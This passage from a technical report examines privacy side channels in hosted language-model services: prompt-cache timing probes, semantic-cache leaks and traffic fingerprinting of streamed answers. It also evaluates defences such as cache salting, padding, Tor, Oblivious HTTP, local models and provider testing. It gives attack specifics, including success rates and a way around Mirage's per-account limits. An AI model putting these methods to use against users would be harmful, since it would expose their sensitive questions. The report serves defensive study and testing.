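Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average times for cache misses and hits divided by the typical spread of the times, fell from 0.78 to 0.21 once two background programs were sending requests. Increasing the number to eight made no clear further difference. On a pair of linked machines, *d* also fell, from 3.42 to 0.51. Two small trials with SGLang were inconclusive.

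With no added traffic, the cached request was faster in 79% of pairs. With two programs adding traffic, it was faster in 63%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An attacker who could take nine independent measurements and go with the majority would be right about 98% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. But each measurement needs a cache that the attacker's earlier probes have not filled.

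Abu Bakar does not regard a busy server as a defence, and designers shouldn't either, because attackers can wait for a quiet hour. Abu Bakar notes another effect of heavy load in the PromptPeek study, where the attack extracted less text above about 200 simultaneous users because the server ran short of memory and discarded stored prompts sooner.

### Defences on the server

The simplest protection is a separate cache for each customer. A server can create one by salting, which means adding a secret value σ to the calculation of the first identifier:

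*h*₀ = *H*(σ, tokens of block 0)

Each identifier depends on the one before it, so the salt σ changes them all. Two customers with different salts never share a block, even if their prompts are identical. vLLM accepts a salt with each request in the `cache_salt` field. KVGov, Addagada's proposed system, derives the salt from the customer's identity and a secret that only the server holds.

The efficiency lost by giving each customer a separate cache depends on how often different customers send the same text. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small, since different customers' prompts seldom begin with the same long text. Chu and colleagues measured reuse in three public collections of prompts and found that reuse between users was 25%, 9% and 63%, while reuse by the same user was 7%, 31% and 0%.

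Chu and colleagues' SafeKV and *Mirage* both try to keep the shared cache and protect only what needs protecting.

| Defence | How it works | Where it was tested | Result against attacks | Effect on first-token latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | No reuse between customers | Hardware | At most 1% success | From 2% longer to several times as long |
| KVGov | Salts from a server secret | Simulation, using measured timings | 0% by construction | Not measured |
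| SafeKV | Shares only blocks that a detector has cleared | Eight NVIDIA H20 processors | Hits and misses looked alike in over 94% of test windows | 12% longer on Qwen3-235B, 34% on DeepSeek-R1 |
| *Mirage* | Delays hits when someone seems to be probing | A running SGLang server, three models | At most 0.4% success | Under 2% longer for public prompts; 418 instead of 150 ms under attack |

The latency figures compare each defence with a fully shared cache. The added latency from separate caches varied widely with the model, the load and the kind of traffic. Chu and colleagues measured an increase of 2% to 9% on Llama 2 13B and 118% in long conversations with DeepSeek-R1. *Mirage* reports that latency rose by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters and several-fold on the smallest model under heavier load.

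KVGov's perfect score follows from the simulation's assumptions, as Addagada acknowledges. The score adds nothing to the mathematical argument for salting, which is strong on its own. Calculating the salt took about a microsecond on a laptop, so nearly all of the overhead in practice would come from lost cache sharing.

SafeKV treats every new cache block as private at first. It then checks the text in the background, first with fixed patterns such as the format of a phone number, then with a small language model and, in doubtful cases, with the main model. Blocks that pass are shared with all customers. Chu and colleagues tested SafeKV on prompts containing personal data, such as names and account numbers, so it is unclear whether it would protect a question about abuse that names nobody.

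SafeKV also withdraws a shared block if its pattern of use looks suspicious, but the paper describes the trigger in two opposite ways. In one passage, the trigger is many different users suddenly accessing a block that one person had used, while in another it is a few users accounting for many hits. Anyone building the safeguard would have to decide which behaviour to watch for.

*Mirage* counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening. With the default setting, the first gets a normal reply, and a second sent soon after triggers a delay. The server still reuses the stored work, so on an 8-billion-parameter model it handled about 1.6 times as many requests as a server with separate caches.

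By default, *Mirage* does not delay a user's first request, which is adequate when the secret is hard to guess. The default is weak when the secret is one of 50 possible diagnoses, because *Mirage* counts requests separately for each logged-in user, so an attacker with 50 accounts gets 50 undelayed guesses. The operator can choose to delay the first request too, but then every honest user waits. Even under the default, an honest user who asks two questions about the same record in quick succession would trigger the delay. The latency test did not cover this case, because it used a single first visit.

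### A random value in the prompt

API users can't change the provider's server, but they can salt a prompt by putting a random value in its text. Suppose the clinic's software starts each prompt with a random 128-bit number. A co-tenant who knows the template and guesses the right diagnosis must also guess the number, which has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values. Written in hexadecimal, the number adds at most 32 tokens.

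The value must be random. An eight-digit customer number has only 100 million possibilities, and an attacker may already know it.

The clinic must also decide how often to change the value. If the value changes with every request, no request matches an earlier one and the clinic loses all its savings. Keeping the same value for each user lets that user's later requests match. A new value for each conversation saves nearly as much, because most reuse by a single user comes from resending the conversation so far.

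Addagada suggests salting from the point where prompts begin to differ, so that customers can still share the standard instructions. For a prompt with 2,000 common tokens and 119 private ones, Addagada estimates from the A100 timings that this would keep 93% of the time saved by full sharing, but did not test it. vLLM's `cache_salt` always covers the whole prompt, but an application can get the same effect by placing its random value between the shared instructions and the user's text.

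The table applies these choices to the legal-advice service. It assumes 2,000 tokens of instructions, a user who asks five questions in one sitting, and a provider that charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens and nothing extra for storing them. The second column shows the cost of the instructions alone, expressed as the equivalent number of full-price tokens.

| Random value | Cost of the instructions | What a co-tenant could test |
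|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 tokens | The instructions, and any guessable text after them |
| After the instructions, one per user | 1,000 tokens | The instructions only |
| At the very start, one per user | 2,800 tokens | Nothing |
| At the very start, one per request | 10,000 tokens | Nothing |

The first two rows assume that other users' requests keep the instructions in the cache. The second design is the best choice unless the instructions themselves are secret.

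### Who shares a cache

For a company whose staff are its only users, the provider's limits on cache sharing may be enough. The table gives the sharing rules that Gu and colleagues found in late 2024 and the storage times that Chu and colleagues listed in 2025. Providers can change both at any time, so a designer should check the current documentation before relying on them.

| Service | Who shares a cache | How long it keeps a prompt |
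|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Members of one organisation | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Anthropic | Members of one organisation | 5 minutes |
| Google | Not established; the audit detected no caching | 1 hour by default |
| DeepSeek | One user account | Hours to days |
| vLLM | Everyone on the server, unless requests carry different salts | The operator decides |

If everyone at a company shares one API organisation, any employee with an account could in principle test whether the managing director's prompts concern a planned takeover. Gu and colleagues suggest setting up separate organisations for groups that should not see each other's information.

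None of these boundaries protects the users of one application from each other. The legal-advice service sends every question through its own account, so the provider sees a single customer and may reuse one user's stored text for the next. Song and colleagues demonstrated the risk with a document summariser they built on DeepSeek's API. One user uploaded documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. Another user of the same application then submitted documents from a list of 200 and timed the replies. From these timings, the second user could identify the first user's documents with 89% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

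These documents were two to five times as long as the prompts in Gu and colleagues' audit, which may be why DeepSeek's timing revealed these documents but not those prompts. Half of the listed documents had been uploaded. If only one in 100 had been, there would have been about five false matches for every correct one. Even so, a law firm would not want an opponent to be able to check whether the firm was working on a particular contract.

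Each user or conversation needs its own random value. A single value for the whole application would not prevent this attack, because the application would put the same value in front of the attacker's text.

### The application's own semantic cache

Some applications keep a second kind of cache, which stores finished answers. When a new question is similar enough in meaning to an earlier one, the application returns the earlier answer without calling the model. This semantic cache saves money if many people ask the same things, but it creates the co-tenant's side channel inside the application. The signal is also much stronger, because a hit takes milliseconds, while a miss takes as long as the model takes to answer.

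With a semantic cache, attackers don't have to guess the exact words of a prompt. Song and colleagues tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with questions that linked a person's name to an illness. Their probes detected the right combination 81% of the time with one attempt and 95% with five. The probes were less good at telling illnesses apart, wrongly reporting a hit in 12% to 15% of cases when the same person had asked about a different one.

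In *Mirage*'s test of a similar cache, an attacker could tell almost every time whether someone had asked about a given medical topic. The attacker could also pick the right topic out of 40 between 54% and 62% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A version of *Mirage* that checks for users who ask about many different subjects in quick succession reduced these rates to about the level of guessing.

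Salting doesn't protect a semantic cache, because the cache compares questions by meaning, and two questions with different salts still mean the same thing. The application has to either limit the search to the current user's earlier questions or remove names and other private details before comparing. Song and colleagues estimate that removing these details adds about 4% to the running time.

A semantic cache may pose a greater danger than timing leaks, because it gives one user an answer that the model wrote for another, and the answer may repeat details from that other person's question. The legal-advice service can avoid both problems by sharing only answers that its staff wrote in advance to general questions, such as which form starts a divorce. It should send them in the same padded stream as all other answers, because an unusually quick reply would let an observer on the user's network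 infer that the question was a standard one.

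## VPNs, relays, confidential computing and local models

Padding, token batching and dummy packets reduce what observers can learn from traffic without changing who can see it. The measures in this section hide traffic from some observers or separate it from the user's identity, but mostly leave packet sizes and timing unchanged. The table shows which of the six conditions for harm each one weakens.

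| Measure | What it does | Condition it weakens | Who can still record the trace | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | Sends all of a device's traffic through one company's server | Singling out the exchange, reliable flags; beyond that server, tying the exchange to a person | The user's network, the VPN company, networks near the website | A fee, and trust in the VPN company |
| Tor | Sends traffic through three relays run by volunteers | The same as a VPN | The user's network, the first and last relays, networks near the website | Slower answers |
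| Encrypted Client Hello | Hides the server's name when a connection opens | Singling out the exchange | Everybody on the path | The provider has to support it |
| Private cloud link | Keeps the upstream link inside one cloud company's network | Recording the link | The cloud company | A fee, and dependence on one cloud |
| Oblivious HTTP | Separates the user's address from the request | Tying the exchange to a person | The user's network, the relay, networks near the provider | A second organisation, extra delay |
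| Confidential computing | Keeps the text from the server's operator | None | Everybody on the path | Few services to choose from |
| Local model | Answers on the user's own device | Recording the link | Nobody on the network | Hardware, and a less capable model |

### VPNs and Tor

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts every packet a second time and sends it to the VPN company's server, which removes the extra layer and forwards the packet. The user's router and internet provider then see one long connection to that server, but not the legal-advice site's name or address. The VPN company can now observe the traffic as the internet provider could before, including the site's name and address.

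Someone whose partner runs the router benefits more from hiding the site's name than from any amount of padding. But the router still shows that a device is using a VPN, and a new VPN app on a phone may raise suspicion.

A VPN usually turns each packet into one slightly larger packet, so an observer can still see most of the pattern of packet sizes and timing. WireGuard, a widely used VPN protocol, rounds each packet's contents up to a multiple of 16 bytes. Most tokens are shorter than that, so if each token has its own packet, an observer learns only whether the token is longer or shorter than one particular length. The sizes of larger groups of tokens and the total length of the answer can still be visible. If the device has other traffic, it shares the tunnel and makes it harder to tell where an answer starts and ends.

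Microsoft advises worried users to add a VPN but reports no test of one. No published study appears to have measured how well an observer can recognise a conversation's topic through a VPN. In the closest test, *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a classifier could tell which of ten commercial models was answering. The classifier was trained on about 50 minutes of traffic per model. Its F1 score was 85% on traffic from another day, 74% when the client was in Sweden instead of Qatar, and 71% through a VPN server in Germany. Changing networks therefore lowered the score almost as much as the VPN did. The classifier had not been trained on VPN traffic, so an observer who trained one on traces collected through the same VPN would probably do better.

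McDonald and Bar Or's results for delays alone give a rough idea of what an observer could still infer if a VPN hid packet sizes completely. The best classifier for each model scored between 58% and 85%, with a median of about 72%, compared with about 46% for guessing. By the rough calculation used earlier for padded traffic, a score of 72% means that a flag triples the odds. If an observer knew that the user was on the legal-advice site, a flag would raise the probability that the conversation concerned abuse from 20% to 43%. A VPN hides which site the user is on, and for a subject that comes up once in 10,000 conversations, a flag would raise the probability to only about three in 10,000.

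Ordinary network trouble offers less protection. When Zhang and colleagues simulated it by randomly deleting 5% of packets and reordering 5%, their classifier still recognised 95% of medical topics on the GPT-based chatbot. At 10% for each, accuracy fell to 16%, but few connections are that bad.

Tor splits the information a VPN company would have among three relays. The first, called the guard, receives the user's address, the last receives the destination, and no single relay has both. A streamed message of 290 bytes, as in the GPT-5 answer described earlier, fits into one of Tor's 512-byte cells, so the cell's size doesn't reveal the token's length. An observer can still count and time the cells.

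Nobody seems to have published a test of Tor on language-model traffic either, but there is good evidence on websites. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, ran a guard and recorded genuine users' traffic there, without addresses or destinations. They added their own visits to a set of monitored pages, for a total of more than 800,000 traces. With ten other visits for every visit to a monitored page, the best classifier had 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall. If *f* is the false-alarm rate,

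0.922 / (0.922 + 10*f*) = 0.956,

which gives *f* ≈ 0.42%. With 10,000 other visits for every monitored one, the same classifier's precision would be about 2%.

These figures don't apply to conversations with a model, because a web page loads in much the same way each time, whereas a model rarely gives the same answer twice. They do show that Tor's fixed-size cells leave a usable pattern. Newer versions of Tor can also split a connection between two guards. Shadbeh and colleagues found that a guard that saw only one part recognised 52% of monitored visits at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, but a guard with a faster connection attracted more of the traffic and recognised 88%. Splitting doesn't protect against the user's internet provider, which sees both parts.

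Mix networks go further than Tor by adding cover traffic, or dummy packets. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) proposes running models behind a mix network called Echomix. Servers store each request, compute the answer and store that too, which rules out ordinary streaming. The paper gives theoretical estimates of the extra delay and bandwidth for Llama 3 70B.

### Hiding the provider on the upstream link

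Encrypted Client Hello hides the provider's name in the opening message, but the packets still show the provider's address. The extension therefore hides almost nothing if the provider has its own addresses. If the provider shares addresses with thousands of other websites through a content-delivery network, an observer can't tell which of them the application is contacting. The application also has to encrypt its DNS lookup, or the lookup will reveal the name.

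The opening message still contains other clues. Canale and Soulis point to JA3 and JA4, two methods of summarising the message to identify the software library that produced it. If that library is common in AI programs and a long run of small packets follows, this would suggest a language model. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier recognised models without using addresses, although it only had to choose from a known set of models.

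A private cloud link removes some of the observers instead. The large cloud companies let a customer's server reach a model in the same cloud without using the public internet. If the legal-advice service rents its server there, the network operator near the server can't record the exchange with the model, but the cloud company and anybody who taps the cables between its data centres still can. The link doesn't change the users' own connections to the service.

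### Oblivious HTTP

*RFC 9458* (Thomson and Wood) defines Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that prevents any one organisation from seeing both who sent a request and what it contains. The user's software encrypts the request with the public key of the provider's gateway and sends it to a relay run by another organisation. The relay's operator can see who sent the request but can't read it. The relay forwards the request from its own address, so the provider can decrypt it without learning who sent it. The encrypted answer returns the same way. This separation holds as long as the two organisations don't pool their records.

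Both see sizes and times. The relay sees more than an outside observer because users' TLS connections end there, so it knows exactly where each message begins and ends. Thomson and Wood note that observers on both sides of the relay might match messages, and that the relay can make this harder by delaying them. Suppose a relay handles 100 requests a second, all padded to the same size, and holds each for a random time of up to two seconds. A request that leaves the relay could then be any of about 200. Delays help much less with a streamed answer, because its dozens of packets have the same pattern of gaps on both sides.

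In the original Oblivious HTTP protocol, the user's software has to receive the whole answer before decrypting any of it. Pauly and Thomson's *Chunked Oblivious HTTP Messages* (2026) divides the answer into chunks that the software can decrypt as they arrive. The IESG's *Protocol Action* (2026) announced in February that this extension had been approved as a proposed internet standard. Each chunk except the last is preceded by its length, which the relay can read. If a provider puts one token in each chunk, the relay can see the token lengths plus a constant, which makes the attacks on token lengths possible again.

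Oblivious HTTP allows padding but doesn't require it, and the chunked version adds no padding rule. A provider therefore has to pad the text before encrypting each chunk, for instance by sending a 1,024-byte chunk every half second. Pauly and Thomson warn against sending part of a request after seeing part of the answer, because the provider could then time the round trip and estimate how far away the user is. An application avoids this by sending each request in one piece.

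### Why an API key undoes the separation

Thomson and Wood consider the protocol useful only for applications that carry no state, such as a login, from one request to the next. But every request to a commercial API contains a key that identifies the customer for billing, so the provider still knows who the customer is when a relay hides their IP address.

A relay would be pointless between the legal-advice service and the model provider, because the API key identifies the service and the users' IP addresses never reach the provider. A relay between the users and the website makes more sense, because the site would then receive questions without their IP addresses. Requiring users to log in would remove this benefit.

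The text of requests can also link them. A chat client that resends the whole conversation with each question shows the provider which questions belong together, and a name in one of them can link them all to a person.

A reseller can hide its customers from the provider by sending all their requests under a shared key, but the reseller can usually read everything. *KeyPooling* (2026) examined such relay services and found that a provider that can't tell customers apart can't keep their prompt caches apart. This affects a lot of traffic, since OpenRouter, one large reseller, reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month. Customers who use a reseller should put a random value in their prompts, just as an application does to separate its own users.

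### Anonymous tokens

Anonymous tokens try to replace the key with proof that somebody has paid or is entitled to use the service. They rely on blind signatures, which let an issuer sign a token without seeing it. In simplified form, the user's device picks a random token *t* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer

*m* = *H*(*t*) · *r*^*e* mod *N*,

where *H* is a hash function and *e* and *N* are the issuer's public key. The issuer checks that the user is entitled to a token and signs *m* with its private key *d*, which gives

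*m*^*d* = *H*(*t*)^*d* · *r* mod *N*.

The device divides by *r* and keeps *H*(*t*)^*d*, a valid signature on *t*. The issuer has seen only *m*, which looks like a random number, so it can't recognise the token when the device spends it. A provider could sell such tokens in advance, and would then know who had bought them but not who had asked which question.

Apple uses relays and one-time tokens in Private Cloud Compute, a service that runs a larger language model for iPhones and Macs. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. A device identifies itself once and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges this token through a relay for a batch of one-time tokens, then uses them for requests that also go through the relay.

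Dittmar and colleagues found several deviations from the design. Each one-time token contains a hash of the long-lived token and a known value, so anybody who has all three can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple gives all three only to the server that answers the request, which could link requests even without the hash because each one includes the long-lived token. Privacy there depends on the server's software not retaining that token. Dittmar and colleagues could also use the same one-time token between two and five times and use tokens from another Mac. These last two flaws weaken Apple's protection against abuse more than they weaken its users' privacy.

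### Confidential computing

Relays and tokens hide who is asking, but the server still reads the question. Confidential computing is meant to hide the question from the server's operator. The server processes the text in an environment that the operator's staff can't look into, and keeps none of it afterwards. Before sending anything, the user's device checks an attestation, a signed statement of which software the server is running.

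Apple publishes the software images that its servers run, so researchers can test them on their own machines. But according to Dittmar and colleagues, Apple releases only part of the source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the software to confirm that it matches the images. The service has no API, so outside developers can't use it. Google runs a similar service called Private AI Compute.

For the legal-advice service, this kind of design would address the threat from the model provider, which could otherwise leak, misuse or hand over the text. It doesn't address threats from the network, because protecting a server's memory doesn't change the size or timing of the packets it sends. Zhang and colleagues suggest a toolkit that combines Oblivious HTTP with something like Apple's system as a future defence against their attack. Without padding, an observer near the user would still see the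 packet sizes that the attack relies on. If the published software pads its answers, attestation could let users check this instead of trusting the provider.

### Local models

A model on the user's own device sends nothing over the network when it answers. Whether it is fast enough depends mostly on the hardware. Alhazbi and colleagues timed 16 open models with one to nine billion parameters and found that the average time per token was 3 to 10 milliseconds on a GPU and 20 to 140 on a CPU. A 250-token answer would therefore take at most 2.5 seconds on the GPU and 5 to 35 seconds on the CPU. A model with eight billion parameters also needs about 4 GB of memory, even at four bits per parameter.

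The capability lost by running a model locally is harder to quantify, but Apple's choices give an indication. Dittmar and colleagues found that Macs proofread and rewrite text locally but send it to Private Cloud Compute to summarise it or turn it into a table. Their list is from macOS 15.4, and small models have improved since.

Running a model locally still produces some network traffic. The download of several gigabytes when the user installs the model is visible at the router, and if the model searches the web, the names of the sites it visits can reveal the user's question.

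A model on another computer in the same home or office isn't local in this sense, because its answers still travel over a network. Alhazbi and colleagues tested this arrangement without encryption, so anyone who captured the traffic could have read the text. Encryption would have left the timing very clear, because the local network added less than a millisecond to the average gap between tokens.

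The legal-advice service could also run an open model on its own server. This would remove the upstream link and the outside provider, but not the link to each user's home, so the service would still have to pad its answers.

### When the choice of route reveals the question

Keeping sensitive questions on the device and sending the rest to a stronger model seems a sensible way to combine the two approaches, although the observer can see which questions leave the device.

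Suppose the legal-advice site's page includes a small local model. One question in five concerns abuse, and the page keeps 90% of those on the device, along with 5% of the others by mistake. If every visitor asks one question, an observer who sees a visit but no question can work out that the probability of abuse is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%.

The observer can do this without a classifier or packet sizes. The figure would be lower if some visitors left without asking anything, but the design still singles out the people it was meant to protect.

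Sending only the hard questions to a remote model can make sensitive topics easier to detect. Suppose one question in 100 to a health app concerns cancer, and the app sends out 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. Cancer then accounts for 14% of the questions that an observer sees. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 94% on those questions, compared with 48% if the app sent out every question.

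Apple's devices choose between local models and Private Cloud Compute according to the task. Dittmar and colleagues found that the devices do this in the background and that users can't restrict them to local models. A connection to Private Cloud Compute therefore suggests that somebody wants, for example, a summary rather than a spelling check. It is unclear how much a connection reveals about email, because Dittmar and colleagues write that every email goes to the cloud once a user turns on Apple's AI, but their table lists automatic previews as local and only the "Summarize" and "Smart Reply" functions as remote. If the table is right, a connection suggests that somebody is summarising or answering an email.

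To avoid this leak, the choice between a local and a remote model must not depend on the question. The simplest rule is to answer everything locally or everything remotely. A "private mode" that users turn on for sensitive subjects has the same flaw as automatic routing, unless many people also use it for ordinary questions.

If the legal-advice site needs both routes, the page can send a dummy question of the usual padded size whenever the local model answers. The site's server replies with filler in the same pattern as a real answer, without calling the paid model. Each dummy exchange uses some bandwidth but adds no model fees, and an observer on the user's network sees the same traffic whichever model answers.

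## Choosing and testing a provider

A service that queries a remote model depends on the provider for part of its protection, because only the provider controls the packets its servers send. Customers can learn something about a provider from the public record and more by testing their own traffic.

### The disclosure record

By March 2024, Cloudflare had padded the streams of Workers AI, its model-hosting service, in response to the token-length attack by Weiss and colleagues. It acted as soon as it heard about the research, and its customers did not have to change anything.

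McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers about *Whisper Leak* in June 2025. They sent technical descriptions, demonstrated the attack to companies that asked, and waited until November to publish. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October, although Microsoft rated the risk as only moderate. Mistral dates its fix to 27 August in its changelog, earlier than the September date in the paper.

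Other providers declined to act, and several did not answer repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or do not name these companies or describe their reasons.

It is also unclear how many companies the researchers notified. The paper reports notifying 28 providers, but it tested 28 models from only 11 companies. Either the researchers also warned at least 17 companies whose services they had not tested, or they confused models with providers. The four companies with fixes are a seventh of 28 or just over a third of 11. Microsoft's announcement called this an "industry-wide response", which is too generous by either count.

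### Where providers stand in late 2026

OpenAI has the clearest documentation. In September 2026, the reference for its Responses API stated that padding was on by default. RubyDoc.info's *OpenAI::Models::Chat::ChatCompletionStreamOptions* gives the same default for the older Chat Completions API. OpenAI also uses this default when a customer streams a stored answer again.

OpenAI promises this padding only for "delta" events, the messages that carry new pieces of an answer. A Responses stream also contains events that deliver a completed item, and the size of these events could reveal the item's total length. Customers who want to hide that length should check these events too.

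Mistral's changelog mentions padding only for its Completion API. AWS's *ContentBlockDeltaEvent*, in a copy from March 2026, lists only a position number and the new content for the equivalent message on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Amazon may still send padding, since OpenAI has a padding field that its own list of message fields omits.

| Provider | API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
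| OpenAI | Padding since August 2025, on by default in 2026 | Token batching and padding in 2025; not checked since |
| Microsoft | Padding on Azure since October 2025; current documentation not checked | Not checked |
| Mistral | Padding in the Completion API since August 2025 | Not checked |
| xAI | Fix in August 2025; current documentation not checked | Not checked |
| Cloudflare | Padding on Workers AI since 2024; not checked since | Not checked |
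| Amazon | No padding field in the documented message in March 2026 | Not checked |
| Anthropic | Several tokens per message in 2025; current documentation not checked | Token batching and padding in 2025; not checked since |
| Google | Several tokens per message in 2025; current documentation not checked | Token batching and padding in 2025; not checked since |
| DeepSeek | No fix reported by November 2025; current documentation not checked | No defence in 2025; not checked since |

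An entry of "Not checked" is not evidence for or against a company. That company's customers still have to read the current documentation, ask the company, or measure the traffic. The 2025 entries for chat products come from Zhang and colleagues.

### Why published attack scores are not a ranking

A provider's score in *Whisper Leak* is not enough reason to choose it. McDonald and Bar Or tested only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku. Their best classifier scored 91.2% on it, higher than on any model from Google or Amazon, although Kaspersky's *How to eavesdrop on a neural network* calls Anthropic's models "inherently less susceptible" to the attack. The score also depends on how the server groups tokens, which Anthropic could change without changing the model.

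The scores predate the fixes and are also for models that are now old. OpenAI still listed all four of its tested models in September 2026, but by then its example was GPT-6 Astra.

The choice of host can matter as much as the choice of model. McDonald and Bar Or tested four models on both their developers' servers and Microsoft's, and every setup sent about one token per message.

| Model | Best score, developer's servers | Best score, Microsoft's servers |
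|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98.0% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 97.1% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The projections for one target conversation among 10,000 others exaggerate such differences. At 20% recall, the projected precision for GPT-4o mini is 100% on OpenAI's servers and 1.5% on Microsoft's. With the test size estimated earlier, three false alarms explain the whole gap:

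0.2 / (0.2 + 10,000 × 3/2,343) ≈ 1.5%.

A low score also doesn't show that a company set out to protect its users. McDonald and Bar Or think Google, Anthropic and Alibaba probably group tokens to send fewer messages or refresh the screen less often. A company that groups tokens for speed may stop when it finds something faster. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score may be too low because the classifiers had only two thirds of the usual data for it.

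Amazon's low scores are harder to explain. Nova Lite sent about 2.2 tokens per message, but Nova Pro sent about one, so grouping tokens cannot explain why Nova Pro's packet sizes revealed so little about its answers. Undocumented padding might be the reason, and a customer can check for it by looking at the raw messages.

### Questions for a contract or security review

| Question | What a good answer includes |
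|---|---|
| Do you pad streamed answers by default? | A documented setting, not just a statement that the traffic is encrypted |
| Which endpoints, models and regions does the padding cover? | Tool calls, reasoning summaries and final messages as well as text |
| What can an observer still see? | Packet counts, timing and total length, with test results |
| Can we get answers without streaming, or in batches? | Time limits, prices and how long you store the files |
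| How did you respond to the 2024 and 2025 reports? | Dates, a description of the fix and a contact for researchers |
| Will you tell us before you change padding, token grouping or speculative decoding? | A notice period and a place where you announce changes |
| Who shares our prompt cache, and can we turn it off? | Sharing within one customer at most |
| May we record and test our own traffic? | Written permission for automated questions on sensitive subjects |

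Customers who reach a model through a reseller or cloud partner should ask that company the first three questions, because its servers produce the stream they receive.

Test results need some detail to be useful. Microsoft announced that padding on Azure removed the practical risk, but omitted the paper's qualifications that this was only likely and applied to current attack techniques. A reviewer should therefore ask which models and classifiers a company tested, and how many false alarms there were.

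Notice of changes matters because a customer may not be able to see them. OpenAI's Chat Completions responses can include a `system_fingerprint` field, which identifies the server configuration and helps customers notice when it changes. By August 2026, OpenAI had marked this field as deprecated, a warning to developers not to rely on it. Choosing a dated version such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` fixes the model, but OpenAI could still change how its servers group and send tokens.

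OpenAI gives customers some control over caching. With GPT-5.6 and later models, customers can keep a request from using the prompt cache by setting the caching mode to `explicit` and marking no part of the prompt for storage.

Customers should ask the provider whether testing is allowed before they start, because thousands of questions about abuse or money laundering could look like misuse. In McDonald and Bar Or's study, providers' content filters blocked even some questions unrelated to the topic being tested.

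A large customer may be able to turn the answers into contract terms. For example, the provider could agree to keep padding on by default for every streaming endpoint the customer uses, and to give 30 days' notice before changing it. Smaller customers usually have to accept standard terms, so they depend more on changelogs and their own tests.

### Testing the traffic

The easiest test is to look at the decrypted messages and check whether they contain a padding field, how many tokens each one holds and how much their lengths vary. A developer needs the raw response for this, because a programming library may discard the padding.

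Customers have to attack their own traffic to estimate what an observer could infer from it. They can start from the code that McDonald and Bar Or published, or from the code and data that Pouryousef and colleagues released with their benchmark. The legal-advice service could use the following procedure.

1. Record only test accounts and invented questions. A collection of real users' traces would itself be sensitive. McDonald and Bar Or used tcpdump, a common packet-capture program, on rented servers. The service should record both the upstream link and a typical home connection, because its own server changes the stream in between.

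2. Write questions about abuse and about neighbouring subjects such as divorce, custody and rent, in the words that users would choose. Send them in random order. If all the questions about abuse went out on Monday and the others on Tuesday, the classifier might learn to recognise Monday's server load.

3. Keep all recordings of a prompt together, either in training or in testing, as Pouryousef and colleagues did. Otherwise the classifier may only recognise the question. The same rule should apply to the unrelated questions and to the validation data that determine when training stops. McDonald and Bar Or's validation set, unlike their test set, could contain more recordings of target questions from the training set.

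4. Alternate between requests with a defence on and requests with it off, and train new classifiers for each setting. An observer would also adapt to the defence. OpenAI's `include_obfuscation` option makes this comparison easy on the upstream link. On the downstream link, the developers can switch their own padding on and off.

5. Choose the alarm threshold before looking at the test data. Report the recall, the number of false alarms, the number of unrelated conversations and the precision at a realistic base rate.

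6. Repeat the test after any change of model, provider, region, server software or web framework. OpenAI also offers several speeds of service, and each answer states which one it used. Testers should record this, because a faster service produces different timing.

The classifiers should use everything an observer could record. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all packet-size statistics from their classifier of ten models, its accuracy stayed at about 96%, and removing the timing statistics had just as little effect. Removing the burst statistics lowered accuracy to 86%. Several statistics contain the same information, so a test that checks only packet sizes could make a weak defence look successful.

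### How many conversations a test needs

Even if a test produces no false alarms, the number of unrelated conversations in it limits how low a false-alarm rate it can establish. By the earlier 3/*n* rule, a tester needs about 300,000 unrelated conversations without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. The table gives the lowest precision compatible with finding no false alarms, assuming the classifier catches 20% of the target conversations.

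| Unrelated conversations, no false alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Lowest precision, one target per 10,000 others | Lowest precision, one conversation in five on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 98% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 17% | 99.8% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 67% | over 99.9% |

The legal-advice service therefore needs only a few hundred conversations to discover a serious leak of its most common sensitive subject, but it takes far more to show that an observer could search a general chatbot's traffic for a rare subject.

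The larger test is affordable for a company. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's normal prices, 300,000 answers of 250 tokens cost $750, and including 2,000 tokens of instructions with every question would add up to another $1,200. If each answer takes five seconds, 20 parallel connections need about 21 hours. The cheaper batch endpoints are no use because they don't stream. Collecting enough different questions is harder, because 100 recordings of each of 3,000 questions would not count as 300,000 independent tests.

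Showing that an attack works badly takes fewer conversations. Suppose a classifier catches 20% of the target conversations and raises 30 false alarms in 10,000 unrelated ones. Its actual false-alarm rate is then probably at least 0.2%, so its precision on general traffic would be no more than about 1%. This result applies only to the tested classifier, and an observer may have a better classifier or more training data.

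Between full tests, the service can send the same ten questions every day and compare the number of messages, their sizes and the time between them with earlier results. If the sizes start to vary with word length, the padding has probably stopped working.

A provider can follow the same procedure before it releases a model or changes its servers. It can also test every region and speed of service, which most customers can't afford.

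### Reasons for not fixing the leak

McDonald and Bar Or say only that providers weighed the risks and benefits differently. Providers' most likely objections to a fix are that it uses extra bandwidth, that it breaks existing software, and that nobody is likely to use the attack.

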